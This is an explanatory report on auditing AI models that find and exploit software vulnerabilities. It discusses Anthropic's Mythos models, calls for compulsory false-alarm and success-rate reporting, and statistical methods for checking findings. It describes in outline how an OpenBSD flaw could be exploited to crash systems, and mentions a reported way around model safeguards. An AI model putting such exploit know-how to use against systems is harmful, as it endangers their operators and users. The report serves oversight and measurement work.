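# Independent audits and compulsory performance reporting for AI models that find and exploit software flaws

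## AI models that find software flaws, and the call for outside checks

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Such a model is dual-use, because a criminal can use it to break into the same systems that a hospital's technicians would use it to repair. The companies that build these models decide what the public learns about how often the attacks work and how often a reported flaw does not exist. Under proposals for independent audits and compulsory performance reporting, the law would require companies to publish these figures, and outsiders would check them.

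### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and severity

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains one that a model from the researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic, found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could therefore report a start about two billion places away from the real data, which would overflow the computer's arithmetic and cause two contradictory comparisons to both come out true. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the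 deleted one, and crash.

An exploit is the working code or steps that use a vulnerability to do something the software should prevent. Here the exploit is little more than a malformed message. The patch, the change that removes the flaw, is a short check that skips any stretch with an impossible start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the patch in OpenBSD's public code history. The lines around it are about 27 years old.

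A severity rating, usually on a scale from low to critical, sums up how much harm an attacker could do with a flaw and how easily. The rating is partly a matter of judgment. For example, Carlini and colleagues call one flaw the most critical vulnerability they found in OpenBSD, while the OpenBSD project listed its patch as a "reliability fix".

The software's maintainers judge reports of flaws and write the patches. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes it only after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

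### How a model searches code

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, works as an agent. It runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step, sometimes working through the night. Carlini and colleagues put the program under test and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the highest-ranked, under an instruction that amounts to "find a security vulnerability". Each copy reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and repeats the process. At the end, it either states that it found nothing or produces a bug report with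 an exploit and the steps to reproduce the flaw.

That report is only a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody has checked. Another copy of the model reads it and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which filters out valid but trivial flaws. The next step is triage, which means deciding which candidates are real, how serious they are and which to report. Human contractors check the most severe ones before Anthropic tells the maintainer.

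A candidate that turns out not to be a vulnerability is a false alarm. The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether one counts them in the model's first output, after the second copy has read it, or among the reports that reach maintainers.

Checking is almost automatic for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it should not. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors, so an exploit that triggers it demonstrates a real flaw. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms among their findings in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. But they had concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. No such tool detects a missing permission check, so someone has to read the code and decide whether the flaw is real.

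### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead describes a plan to provide the model for defensive use to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similarly capable models to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits.

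The public evidence for this decision was a claim that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, along with some benchmark results (including counts of working Firefox exploits) and a handful of cases. The cases were the OpenBSD flaw, a chain of Linux flaws that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. These are real feats, but Anthropic picked them, and its announcement omits the severity of the FFmpeg flaw, which Carlini and colleagues put below critical and thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

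Carlini and colleagues had a decent reason for showing so little. Over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the documents they were withholding, and promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that it existed in April and has not changed since. The hashes cannot show whether the withheld findings are typical or how many candidate flaws were discarded.

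Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said on launch day that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But he thought the caution was warranted because credible security professionals had already been warning about what such models could do.

Access has widened since then. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it added about 150 organizations in June, and a week later it released a public model of the same class with safeguards to stop or limit harmful use. By late November, according to Anthropic, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, but the public version diverts many security questions to weaker models. Vetted defenders apply for the restricted version through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers of access.

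### What Schneier and Lie asked for

Ten days after the launch, the security technologist Bruce Schneier posted *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and first published in *The Globe and Mail*. Schneier and Lie (2026) took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness and did not accuse the company of bad faith. They objected that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not judge the rest.

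The missing figure that mattered most to Schneier and Lie was the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. A model that accurately finds and exploits hundreds of flaws without help would change computer security, but if those hundreds are mixed with thousands of false alarms and broken attacks, skilled people still have to sort them. The showcased examples would look the same in both cases. Schneier and Lie had some grounds for worry, because independent researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in code that maintainers had already fixed.

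The nearest thing Anthropic had published was a check of 198 vulnerability reports, in which its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. (Schneier and Lie misstate this slightly, writing that the contractors agreed 198 times.) The result is respectable, but it measures agreement about how severe the flaws were. Anthropic's procedure also has the model filter its own output before human reviewers receive the most severe findings, so the result can't be used to calculate how many false alarms there were before filtering.

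Schneier and Lie's essay said it was unclear how much of an advance Mythos was, because the security company Aisle had replicated many of the published finds with smaller, cheaper models. Epoch AI, a research group, later gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, which is a separate skill from spotting flaws. The model's power is therefore no longer much in doubt, but benchmarks of exploit-building do not supply the missing false-alarm rate.

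They also worried that one private company, by choosing who got the model, was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer if it overlooked a hospital or a power grid had no say. They feared in particular for specialist software far from the big vendors. Events bore out the concern about private control to a fair degree. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and OpenAI running its own vetting system. Anthropic has since published its admission criteria and reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, so it no longer decides entirely alone. It keeps the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

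Schneier and Lie made three demands:

- internationally coordinated frameworks for independent auditing;
- compulsory disclosure of aggregate performance metrics, meaning totals and rates over many cases that reveal no single vulnerability;
- funded access to the models for academic and civil-society researchers.

They proposed these as simpler, short-term measures, with regulation to follow after long consultation. The measures are harder than that suggests, because disclosure is compulsory only if some authority can compel it, and international coordination is rarely quick. The part a company could adopt right away is publishing the same metrics voluntarily.

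Readers of Schneier's blog raised two useful objections. One said the essay overlooks a risk of wider access, because every professor who gets the model has graduate students, any of whom might misuse or leak it. This objection applies mainly to the third demand. Another reader, Ray Dillinger, argued that models improve so fast that any remark about false alarms might be out of date within a month or two. Anthropic's move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in under eight months supports his point. A published false-alarm rate therefore needs a model version and a date, and somebody has to measure it again for each release.

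### An audit is not a test, a self-report or a government review

In this report, an audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. An auditor of the Mythos announcement would have asked for the full log of candidates, including the rejected ones, drawn its own sample, and compared the results with what Anthropic published. Three other kinds of scrutiny are easily confused with an audit.

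A capability test measures what a model can do in a set-up the tester has built. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one soon after the launch. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks, and found significant improvement on the simulated attacks. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 runs of the institute's hardest such simulation. These independent results are valuable. They show that a model is dangerous in capable hands, but not whether the maker's own figures about real software are accurate.

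A company's own report, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, can include far more detail than any outside test because the company has all the data, but the company also chooses what to leave out.

In a government review, officials examine a model or its safeguards for their own purposes and don't have to publish their evidence. Some reviews are cooperative. For example, Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, early versions of the filters meant to block misuse, and their testers found weaknesses for the company to fix. The access was similar to that of an audit, but the aim was to improve the filters rather than to check published claims.

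Government intervention can also be abrupt. On June 12, 2026, three days after the first public Mythos-class release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic later restored access. Because the government's evidence was not public and the rebuttal came from the company with the most to lose, outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. An audit against a published standard would at least have given both sides a common set of facts.

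### Who needs the numbers

The lack of outside checks affects software maintainers first. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, on the change from a flood of worthless AI reports to a flood of mostly plausible ones: "I’m spending hours per day on this now." For each report, a maintainer has to decide whether to drop other work and investigate. A maintainer could reasonably read every report from a model if nine in ten held up, but insist on a working exploit before looking if only one in ten did.

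Since August, Anthropic has sold code scans that run on Mythos 5, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer receives suggested patches and findings, each rated for confidence and severity, but cannot prompt the model directly. A hospital choosing between two such products needs to know how many findings its staff will have to check for each real flaw, and how many real flaws each product misses.

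Regulators have to decide whether a company may release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. For these decisions, the false-alarm rate matters less than Schneier and Lie's emphasis on it might suggest. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can find it by testing each attempt on the software, so a model that is wrong most of the time may still be too dangerous to release. Regulators most need to know how often attacks succeed and how often safeguards stop them.

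The public does not make these operational decisions, but it uses the hospitals and power grids in question, and it must judge whether to leave the decisions to the companies at all. Few people could make much use of a log of candidate flaws, so most have to rely on whoever has checked a figure to know whether they can trust it.

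## Choosing which error and success rates to report

Readers can misunderstand a percentage even after an auditor confirms that it is accurate, because people use the same name for fractions with different denominators. For example, a company could truthfully advertise "5% false positives" for a model whose findings are wrong 85% of the time.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a model examines 10,000 functions (named blocks of code), of which 100 contain a vulnerability and 9,900 do not. The model correctly flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

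| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Sound functions | 495 false positives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 candidates | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- Precision is the share of candidates that are real: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 90/585, or 15%.
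- The false-alarm share is the share of candidates that are not real: false positives / (true positives + false positives) = 495/585, or 85%. It always equals one minus precision.
- Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 90/100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that the model wrongly flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 495/9,900, or 5%.

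Precision and recall can come apart, because a model that reports very little can have excellent precision and still miss most of the flaws.

### "True positive rate" has two meanings

In statistics, the true positive rate is recall. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the term this way for software that watches computers for break-ins, defining it as the probability of an alarm given an intrusion. But the glossary of Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerability findings (Anthropic, 2026) uses "true positive rate" to mean precision, the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that those firms confirmed as real. For the invented model, the true positive rate is 90% under the statistical definition and would be 15% under the dashboard's.

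Anthropic states its definition, so a careful reader can work out what the number means, but people often quote headline numbers without their definitions.

"False positive rate" is ambiguous in the same way. Research papers such as *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) divide the false alarms by all the sound code, which gives 5% here. Subtracting the dashboard's kind of true positive rate from 100% gives 85%. Related terms don't help much. Axelsson's "false alarm rate" is the 5% figure, while Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, call the 85% figure the "false discovery rate". The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to print the counts, as in "495 of the 585 reported candidates were not real".

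### Why rare flaws produce so many false alarms

The model in the example seems good at its job, and yet most of what it reports is wrong. The reason is that sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. Statisticians call the share of flawed items the base rate. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

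People are bad at this calculation. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits was surprising. The same arithmetic means that intrusion alarms need very low false alarm rates. Axelsson imagines a small office whose computers log a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if an alarm catches every intrusion, it can go off for no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real.

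A developer can usually improve precision most by lowering the false-positive rate. If the hypothetical model wrongly flags 0.5% of sound functions instead of 5%, false alarms fall from 495 to about 50 and precision rises from 15% to about 65%. If it instead reaches perfect recall but still flags 5% of sound functions, precision rises only to 17%. For nine in ten of its reports to be correct, the model could flag no more than about one sound function in a thousand.

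Because precision depends on the base rate, a developer can also obtain almost any precision by choosing the test. The original model, with its 5% false-positive rate, has a precision of 95% on a collection in which half the functions are flawed. Collections like this are common. In *SATE VI Report*, on a comparison of code-checking tools by the US standards agency NIST, Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) caution that artificial test suites pair every flawed case with a sound one, whereas flaws in working software are much rarer. At the extreme, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) describes a test on flawed functions only, in which precision was 100% "by construction", as the paper points out, because false alarms were impossible.

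Precision may fall on a heavily scanned project simply because there are fewer flaws left to find. Suppose maintainers fix the 90 flaws and run the same model again. Even if it catches nine of the ten that remain, it will also flag about 500 sound functions, so its precision drops below 2%, although the model is no worse than before.

The checking time for each real flaw equals the hours spent per candidate divided by precision. If checking a candidate takes four hours, the 585 candidates take 2,340 hours, or 26 hours for each real flaw. At the lower false-positive rate, there are about 140 candidates, and each real flaw takes 6.2 hours. Four hours is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot with the depth of the check. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours judging 355 warnings and classifying the causes of the errors, or about 25 minutes per warning, but they did not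 have to write a report for a maintainer or build an exploit.

Single overall scores hide most of this. Accuracy, the share of all functions classified correctly, is 95% for the invented model, but a model that never flags anything would score 99%. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) criticizes accuracy for the same reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound code not flagged, is meant to fix the problem, but it rises only from 92.5% to about 95% when the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, even though that change saves three quarters of the checking. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does reflect that change. However, it is 26% both for the invented model and for a second model that finds only 15 of the 100 flaws, with two false alarms. A maintainer would much prefer the second model, though an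 attacker probably wouldn't. Delaitre and colleagues keep recall and precision separate for this reason.

### What counts as one finding

Even with agreed formulas, two honest developers could report very different numbers for the same model, because each has to decide what to count.

An error rate depends on the unit being counted. Li and colleagues ran CodeQL, a traditional checker that applies fixed rules, on a multimedia program called gpac and got 6,345 warnings. They traced 4,827 of these to a single habit of gpac's programmers, who don't check for an empty result from functions that never return one. CodeQL flags every missing check. This produces 4,827 false alarms if one counts warnings but only one if one counts misunderstandings, and a maintainer who spots the pattern can dismiss them all in an afternoon. Anthropic counts each distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produces.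 This is a sensible choice, but the resulting rate depends heavily on how "distinct" is defined.

Duplicates among the real findings are also a problem, because precision doesn't account for them. If the invented model's 90 true positives were only 60 distinct flaws, some of them reported from several places, precision would stay at 15% but the checking time per flaw would rise from 26 hours to 39. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, partly because many of its findings duplicated one another. Its true positive rate also includes real flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic (2026) has a fair reason for this: the firms doing the checking can judge whether a flaw is real, but only the maintainer can decide whether to fix it. Readers still need a separate count of new flaws to judge how much safer the software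 became.

The stage at which precision is measured matters even more. Suppose a second copy of the invented model reads all 585 candidates and throws out nine in ten of the false alarms, along with one in ten of the real flaws. Precision rises from 15% to 62%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%. Both precision figures are correct, but the first describes the model's own judgment and the second describes what people will have to read. In *System Over Model*, Fort, chief scientist at Aisle, gives an example with more stages. Fort had a very cheap model scan the core of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the model's own triage, and Fort then examined only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. One could calculate precision for the original output, the findings that survived triage, or the top 40, and it would presumably be highest for the top 40.

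A developer that publishes precision for reviewed findings should also say what share of all candidates it reviewed and how it chose which ones to review. Anthropic's rate of 94.2%, for example, covers the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, out of 37,966 candidates.

### Is it the model or the software around it?

A model that searches for flaws works inside other software that feeds it code, runs its tests and filters its output. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 specialized agents, some of which look for flaws while others argue for or against each finding, merge duplicates and try to trigger the flaw. It calls the model "one input" and the system "the product."

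Microsoft and Aisle both sell such systems, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but a cleaner comparison by Li and colleagues, who are university researchers, supports it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 110 known flaws in C and C++ programs. The model found 2 of them when run in RepoAudit, a research tool with a fixed procedure, and 66 when run in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which lets the model explore the code freely. Extra information also helped Codex, whose recall on one class of memory flaw rose from 68% to 90% when the researchers gave it a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory.

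A figure for "GPT-5.4" alone would have been close to meaningless. A measurement needs to specify the model version, the set-up and any help the model received. A developer that sells access to the bare model should report results for a set-up that its customers can get.

A success rate is the share of all attempts at a defined task that reach a defined goal under stated conditions, and it can depend heavily on those conditions. Microsoft's system scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks. Each task supplies the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, so the score measures how often the system produces an input that triggers a known flaw, not how often it finds flaws unaided. The descriptions clearly helped, since when the system looked in the wrong part of the code, the cause was usually a vague description. A report also needs to state the number of tries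 allowed, because a model that may try ten times will succeed more often than one that may try once.

Developers can also leave severity vague. A model can reach high precision by reporting real but unimportant flaws. Anthropic's dashboard separates severity ratings by the model, the outside firm and the maintainer, which is good practice because the three can disagree. If a developer publishes only one rating, the maintainer's is probably the most useful to outsiders, although many findings won't have one yet.

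Cost is easy to understate when a report leaves out labor. Fort reports spending under $100 on computing for a weekend that included the whole FreeBSD scan, six models and a second operating system, but that figure excludes the time of the people who checked the best findings. One tool in the comparison by Li and colleagues cost more than $1,200 on a single project. The invented model requires 26 hours of skilled labor per real flaw, so its wages would far exceed either amount.

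### How an average can hide a bad result

Schneier and Lie worried about specialist software far from the big vendors. A developer could publish an accurate precision figure and leave that worry completely untouched, as another invented example shows:

| Type of software | Candidates | Real flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Hospital devices | 100 | 20 | 20% |
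| Both together | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% |

If checking each candidate takes four hours, a hospital that read only the bottom line would expect to spend about 4.6 hours of checking per real flaw but would actually spend 20.

Pooling can also reverse a trend. Suppose the next release's precision rises to 96% for browsers and 30% for hospital devices, and the developer now scans 500 candidates from each. The pooled precision falls from 87.5% to 63%, even though precision improved for both types. A developer could also raise its pooled precision without improving its model, by scanning more of the software on which the model already does well.

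A single project can greatly raise a pooled average, as it did when Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on nine C and C++ projects or parts of projects, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of its 54 warnings, 14 were real, a pooled precision of 26%. But 11 of those 14 came from gpac, where Claude Code gave 15 warnings. In the other eight projects, only 3 of 39 warnings were real, or about 8%, and in five of the eight every warning was a false alarm. The sample is small and the model is several releases old, so these results are weak evidence of what Anthropic's models can do today.

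The remedy is to break the figures down by type of software, programming language and class of flaw. If the categories are too narrow, however, each will hold only a few cases and the percentages will be unreliable. Publishing the counts beside the percentages lets readers see when this has happened.

### Estimating what the model missed

Auditors can measure a model's precision by checking only the flaws it reported, but to measure recall they need a list of every flaw it should have reported. Nobody has such a list for a large program in real use, because even the maintainers don't know about every flaw.

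Delaitre and colleagues describe a choice among imperfect tests. Real software is realistic but has no answer key. Previously known flaws in real software provide one, but a single program rarely has enough of them for reliable statistics. Artificial test programs can supply any number of known flaws but are far simpler than real code. NIST tried to get around this by planting flaws in real programs, but tools did not find the planted flaws at the same rate as the natural ones. One therefore can't simply assume that a tool's recall on planted flaws will hold for natural flaws.

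Microsoft tested its system on both planted and known flaws. The 21 planted flaws were in a sample storage driver that the company uses in job interviews and has never published, so no model could have memorized the answers. The system found all 21 with no false alarms. Microsoft also ran the system on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would have found the flaws that the company had confirmed over five years. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other, which handles internet traffic.

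A perfect score on seven cases is weak evidence, and Microsoft says these results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. The same announcement reports that Microsoft's engineers used the system to find 16 new Windows flaws, 10 of them in the internet component. That component therefore contained more undiscovered flaws than the seven known ones on which the system scored 100%, and nobody knows how many remain. Microsoft also designed its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have made the historical test easier.

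Recall on known flaws can rank tools differently from their results on live software. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code found 192 of 265 known flaws and Codex found 165. On 24 current projects and modules, however, Codex did better: 35 of its 44 warnings were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. The researchers used Codex to judge which warnings were real, which may have biased the results in its favor. They checked 621 of its verdicts, covering all the tools in the study, and agreed with 94% of them. Bias therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a different judge would be preferable.

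Developers should report recall separately for planted flaws and known flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the announcement of a security agent, gives a combined figure of 92%. If planted flaws are easier to find, that figure depends on how many of each kind were tested. For known flaws, developers should also say whether they became public before the model's training cutoff.

A related test runs a tool on the code containing each known flaw, before and after the patch. Delaitre and colleagues give the tool credit only if it flags the flawed version and does not flag the fixed one, and they call the share of such successes the discrimination rate. A tool that flags everything scores 50% precision on a test suite where half the cases are flawed, but its discrimination rate is zero. The test checks for a problem that Schneier and Lie fear, which is that models report plausible flaws in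 code that is already fixed. Fort ran six fairly small models three times each on both versions of the file that held one of the FreeBSD flaws found by Mythos Preview. Five of them never reported the flaw in the patched version, and the sixth reported it once. This result is encouraging but narrow, because it covers a single flaw and ignores any other false alarms the models raised in the same file.

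### Antivirus testers publish both kinds of error

Asking companies to report missed threats and false alarms side by side has a precedent in antivirus testing, which has reported both for years. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, exposed each of 20 consumer products to 10,000 malicious files and a separate set of clean files. It printed the protection rate and the number of false alarms in the same table.

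AV-Comparatives bases its awards on both protection and false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection, missing only 2 of the 10,000 malicious files, but each raised 19 false alarms and dropped to the second award level. Microsoft Defender missed 7 files but raised only 3 false alarms, and it got the top award. Without the false-alarm test, vendors could win easily by flagging files carelessly. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), a high malware score is "effortless" for a product that does this. Similarly, a model that looks for vulnerabilities can reach 100% recall by flagging every function.

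The testers also had to decide what counts as one finding. They group variants of the same malicious program so that one program does not dominate the test, and they count several false alarms within one application as a single false alarm. The table gives the number of false alarms but not the number of clean files, so readers can rank the products but can't calculate a false-positive rate.

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* describes a rival certification scheme that does use a rate, allowing a product to wrongly flag at most 0.05% of clean programs. Virus Bulletin recommends something like 100,000 cases for measuring rates this low, because a product that wrongly flags one in 10,000 clean programs would almost certainly raise no false alarm in a test of 100. It also publishes the results of every test that began as a public one, even if the vendor dislikes them, unless something went wrong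 with the test itself. However, vendors choose whether to enter and pay for the test.

A false-positive rate for vulnerability research will never be quite as solid as one for antivirus products. Testers can be fairly sure that a well-known calculator program is not malware, but a function that everyone believes to be sound may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. If the model finds it, a careless scorer will record a false alarm. Li and colleagues accepted this risk in their test on known flaws by counting as false any warning in a vulnerable file that did not match a known flaw. A recently patched function is a safer choice of "sound" code, at least with respect to the flaw that the patch removed.

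### A minimum reporting set

Ten figures would be enough to prevent the worst misreadings. Developers should report each as both a pair of counts and a percentage, split by type of software, and include the model version, the date and a description of the surrounding software. A company that already reports flaws to maintainers has most of the data for the figures on review, duplicates and severity in its logs. The false-positive rate and the two recall figures require a purpose-built test set, which costs money. A developer that has not measured them should write "not measured" in the row instead of omitting it.

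| Figure | Denominator | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates reviewed | All distinct candidates before triage | Treating a rate for a selected few as a rate for everything the model reported |
| Precision of raw output | Reviewed candidates, drawn from the output before any filtering | Crediting the model with the work of filters and human reviewers |
| Precision after triage | Reports sent to maintainers that have a verdict | Assuming that maintainers receive the raw output |
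| False-positive rate | All pieces of code in the test believed to be sound, including patched versions | Expecting precision from a test full of flaws to hold in ordinary code |
| Recall on known flaws | All previously known flaws in the test, split by whether they became public before the training data ends | Taking a short, accurate list of findings for a thorough search |
| Recall on planted flaws | All planted flaws in the test | Mistaking success on artificial flaws for success on natural ones |
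| Share of duplicates | All candidates confirmed as real | Counting one flaw several times, or an old flaw as new |
| Share at each severity level, with the assessor named | All distinct confirmed flaws | Reading a large number of trivial flaws as a large danger |
| Exploit success rate, with the goal, hints and number of tries | All attempts, including failed and abandoned ones | Taking the best run for a typical run |
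| Hours of human work and computing cost per flaw | All distinct confirmed flaws | Believing that a cheap scan means cheap repairs |

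## Checking a sample of findings to estimate false alarms

Most figures in the minimum reporting set require somebody to decide whether a candidate is real, and models produce candidates much faster than people can check them. If each check takes four hours, one person would need about eight years to check 4,000 candidates. An auditor can get a usable estimate by checking a random sample of 200, which takes about five months.

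### Drawing the sample and judging it

The auditor should start with a list of every distinct candidate from a stated period, including those that a filter threw out. Nobody should be able to change the list once sampling starts. Anthropic has published hashes of documents it was withholding, and the same method would work here. The developer would publish a hash of the full list before the auditor generates the random numbers that pick the sample.

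The auditor then divides the list by severity and type of software, and draws at random within each group. Suppose a model rated 400 of its 4,000 candidates severe and 3,600 minor. A plain random sample of 200 would include only about 20 severe ones, so the auditor draws 100 from each group instead. Say that 80 of the severe candidates and 40 of the minor ones turn out to be real. It would be wrong to add these up and report a precision of 120/200, or 60%, because severe candidates make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the list. The auditor has to weight each group by its true size:

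0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

The share of findings that are real can differ a lot between classes of flaw. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of programs that connect AI models to outside tools, checked 42 of its scanner's findings for each class and found that 56% were real overall. The share was 79% to 93% for flaws that the scanner could recognize from a short piece of text, but only 17% to 24% for flaws that depend on how the program later uses a value.

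Reviewers should judge each candidate without seeing the model's severity rating, its stated confidence or anyone's earlier verdict. Someone who has read "critical, confirmed" will tend to look for reasons to agree. Blinding can't be complete, because reviewers still need the description of the flaw, which is itself an argument that the flaw is real. AI reviewers need blinding too, since *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes language models showing "asymmetric deference" to evidence from code-checking tools when they judge vulnerabilities.

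The reviewers next try to reproduce the flaw by building the program in a clean environment and following the reported steps. If nothing happens, the candidate may still be real, because the flaw may appear only with hardware or settings that the reviewers lack. They should record it as undecided unless reading the code shows why the claim is wrong.

At least two people should judge each candidate, with a third to settle disagreements, which are common. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 security flaws and other bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. An AI agent checked the whole list for errors, and the researchers checked 100 entries without seeing its verdicts. Of those 100, the agent rejected 17 and the researchers rejected 12, with only six in common. Rules for judging help if the auditor writes them before the review starts.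 In a 2008 comparison of code checkers, NIST changed its criteria partway through and so applied them inconsistently.

Finally, the auditor has to report the undecided cases. Suppose the 100 severe candidates consist of 80 real flaws, 12 false alarms and 8 that nobody could settle. Precision is 80% if the undecided cases count as false, 87% if the auditor drops them and 88% if they count as real. *Same Name, Different Server* counts them as false, the cautious choice, while Paina and colleagues leave them out. When Paina and colleagues regraded 180 AI-reported bugs by hand, either they or their panel of AI judges could not decide on 49, more than a quarter. With that many undecided cases, the way the auditor counts them can change the result more than chance variation in the sample does.

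### Margins of error

A different random 100 would have given a slightly different answer. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a share p in a random sample of n cases, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the example, 40 of the 100 minor candidates were real, so the interval is 40% ± 9.6 percentage points, or about 30% to 50%. Checking 400 would halve the margin. The length of the full list hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 100 random candidates give almost the same precision for a list of 36,000 as for one of 3,600.

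For the weighted total, the auditor combines the uncertainty of the two groups:

1.96 × √(0.1² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.9² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 8.7 percentage points

Overall precision is therefore about 35% to 53%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 60% that came from careless adding.

The usual formula breaks down when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Same Name, Different Server* also reports a check of 120 files that the scanner had not flagged, two of which contained a real problem. The formula gives an interval of −0.6% to 4.0%, and a negative rate is impossible. The survey uses a better one, the Wilson interval:

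(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

This gives 0.5% to 5.9%.

If reviewers check n random reports and find no false alarms, the rule of three puts the upper limit of the false-alarm share at roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. When the true share is p, the chance that n random reports contain no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if reviewers check 60 random reports and all are real, up to 5% of the rest could still be false alarms. To claim a false-alarm share below 1%, a developer needs reviewers to check 300 random reports and find no false alarms.

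The rule of three is rough for fewer than about 30 cases. Microsoft's system, for example, found all seven known flaws in a Windows component. The rule puts the upper limit on the share of flaws missed at 43%, while an exact calculation puts it at 35%. Both figures generously assume that the seven are a random sample.

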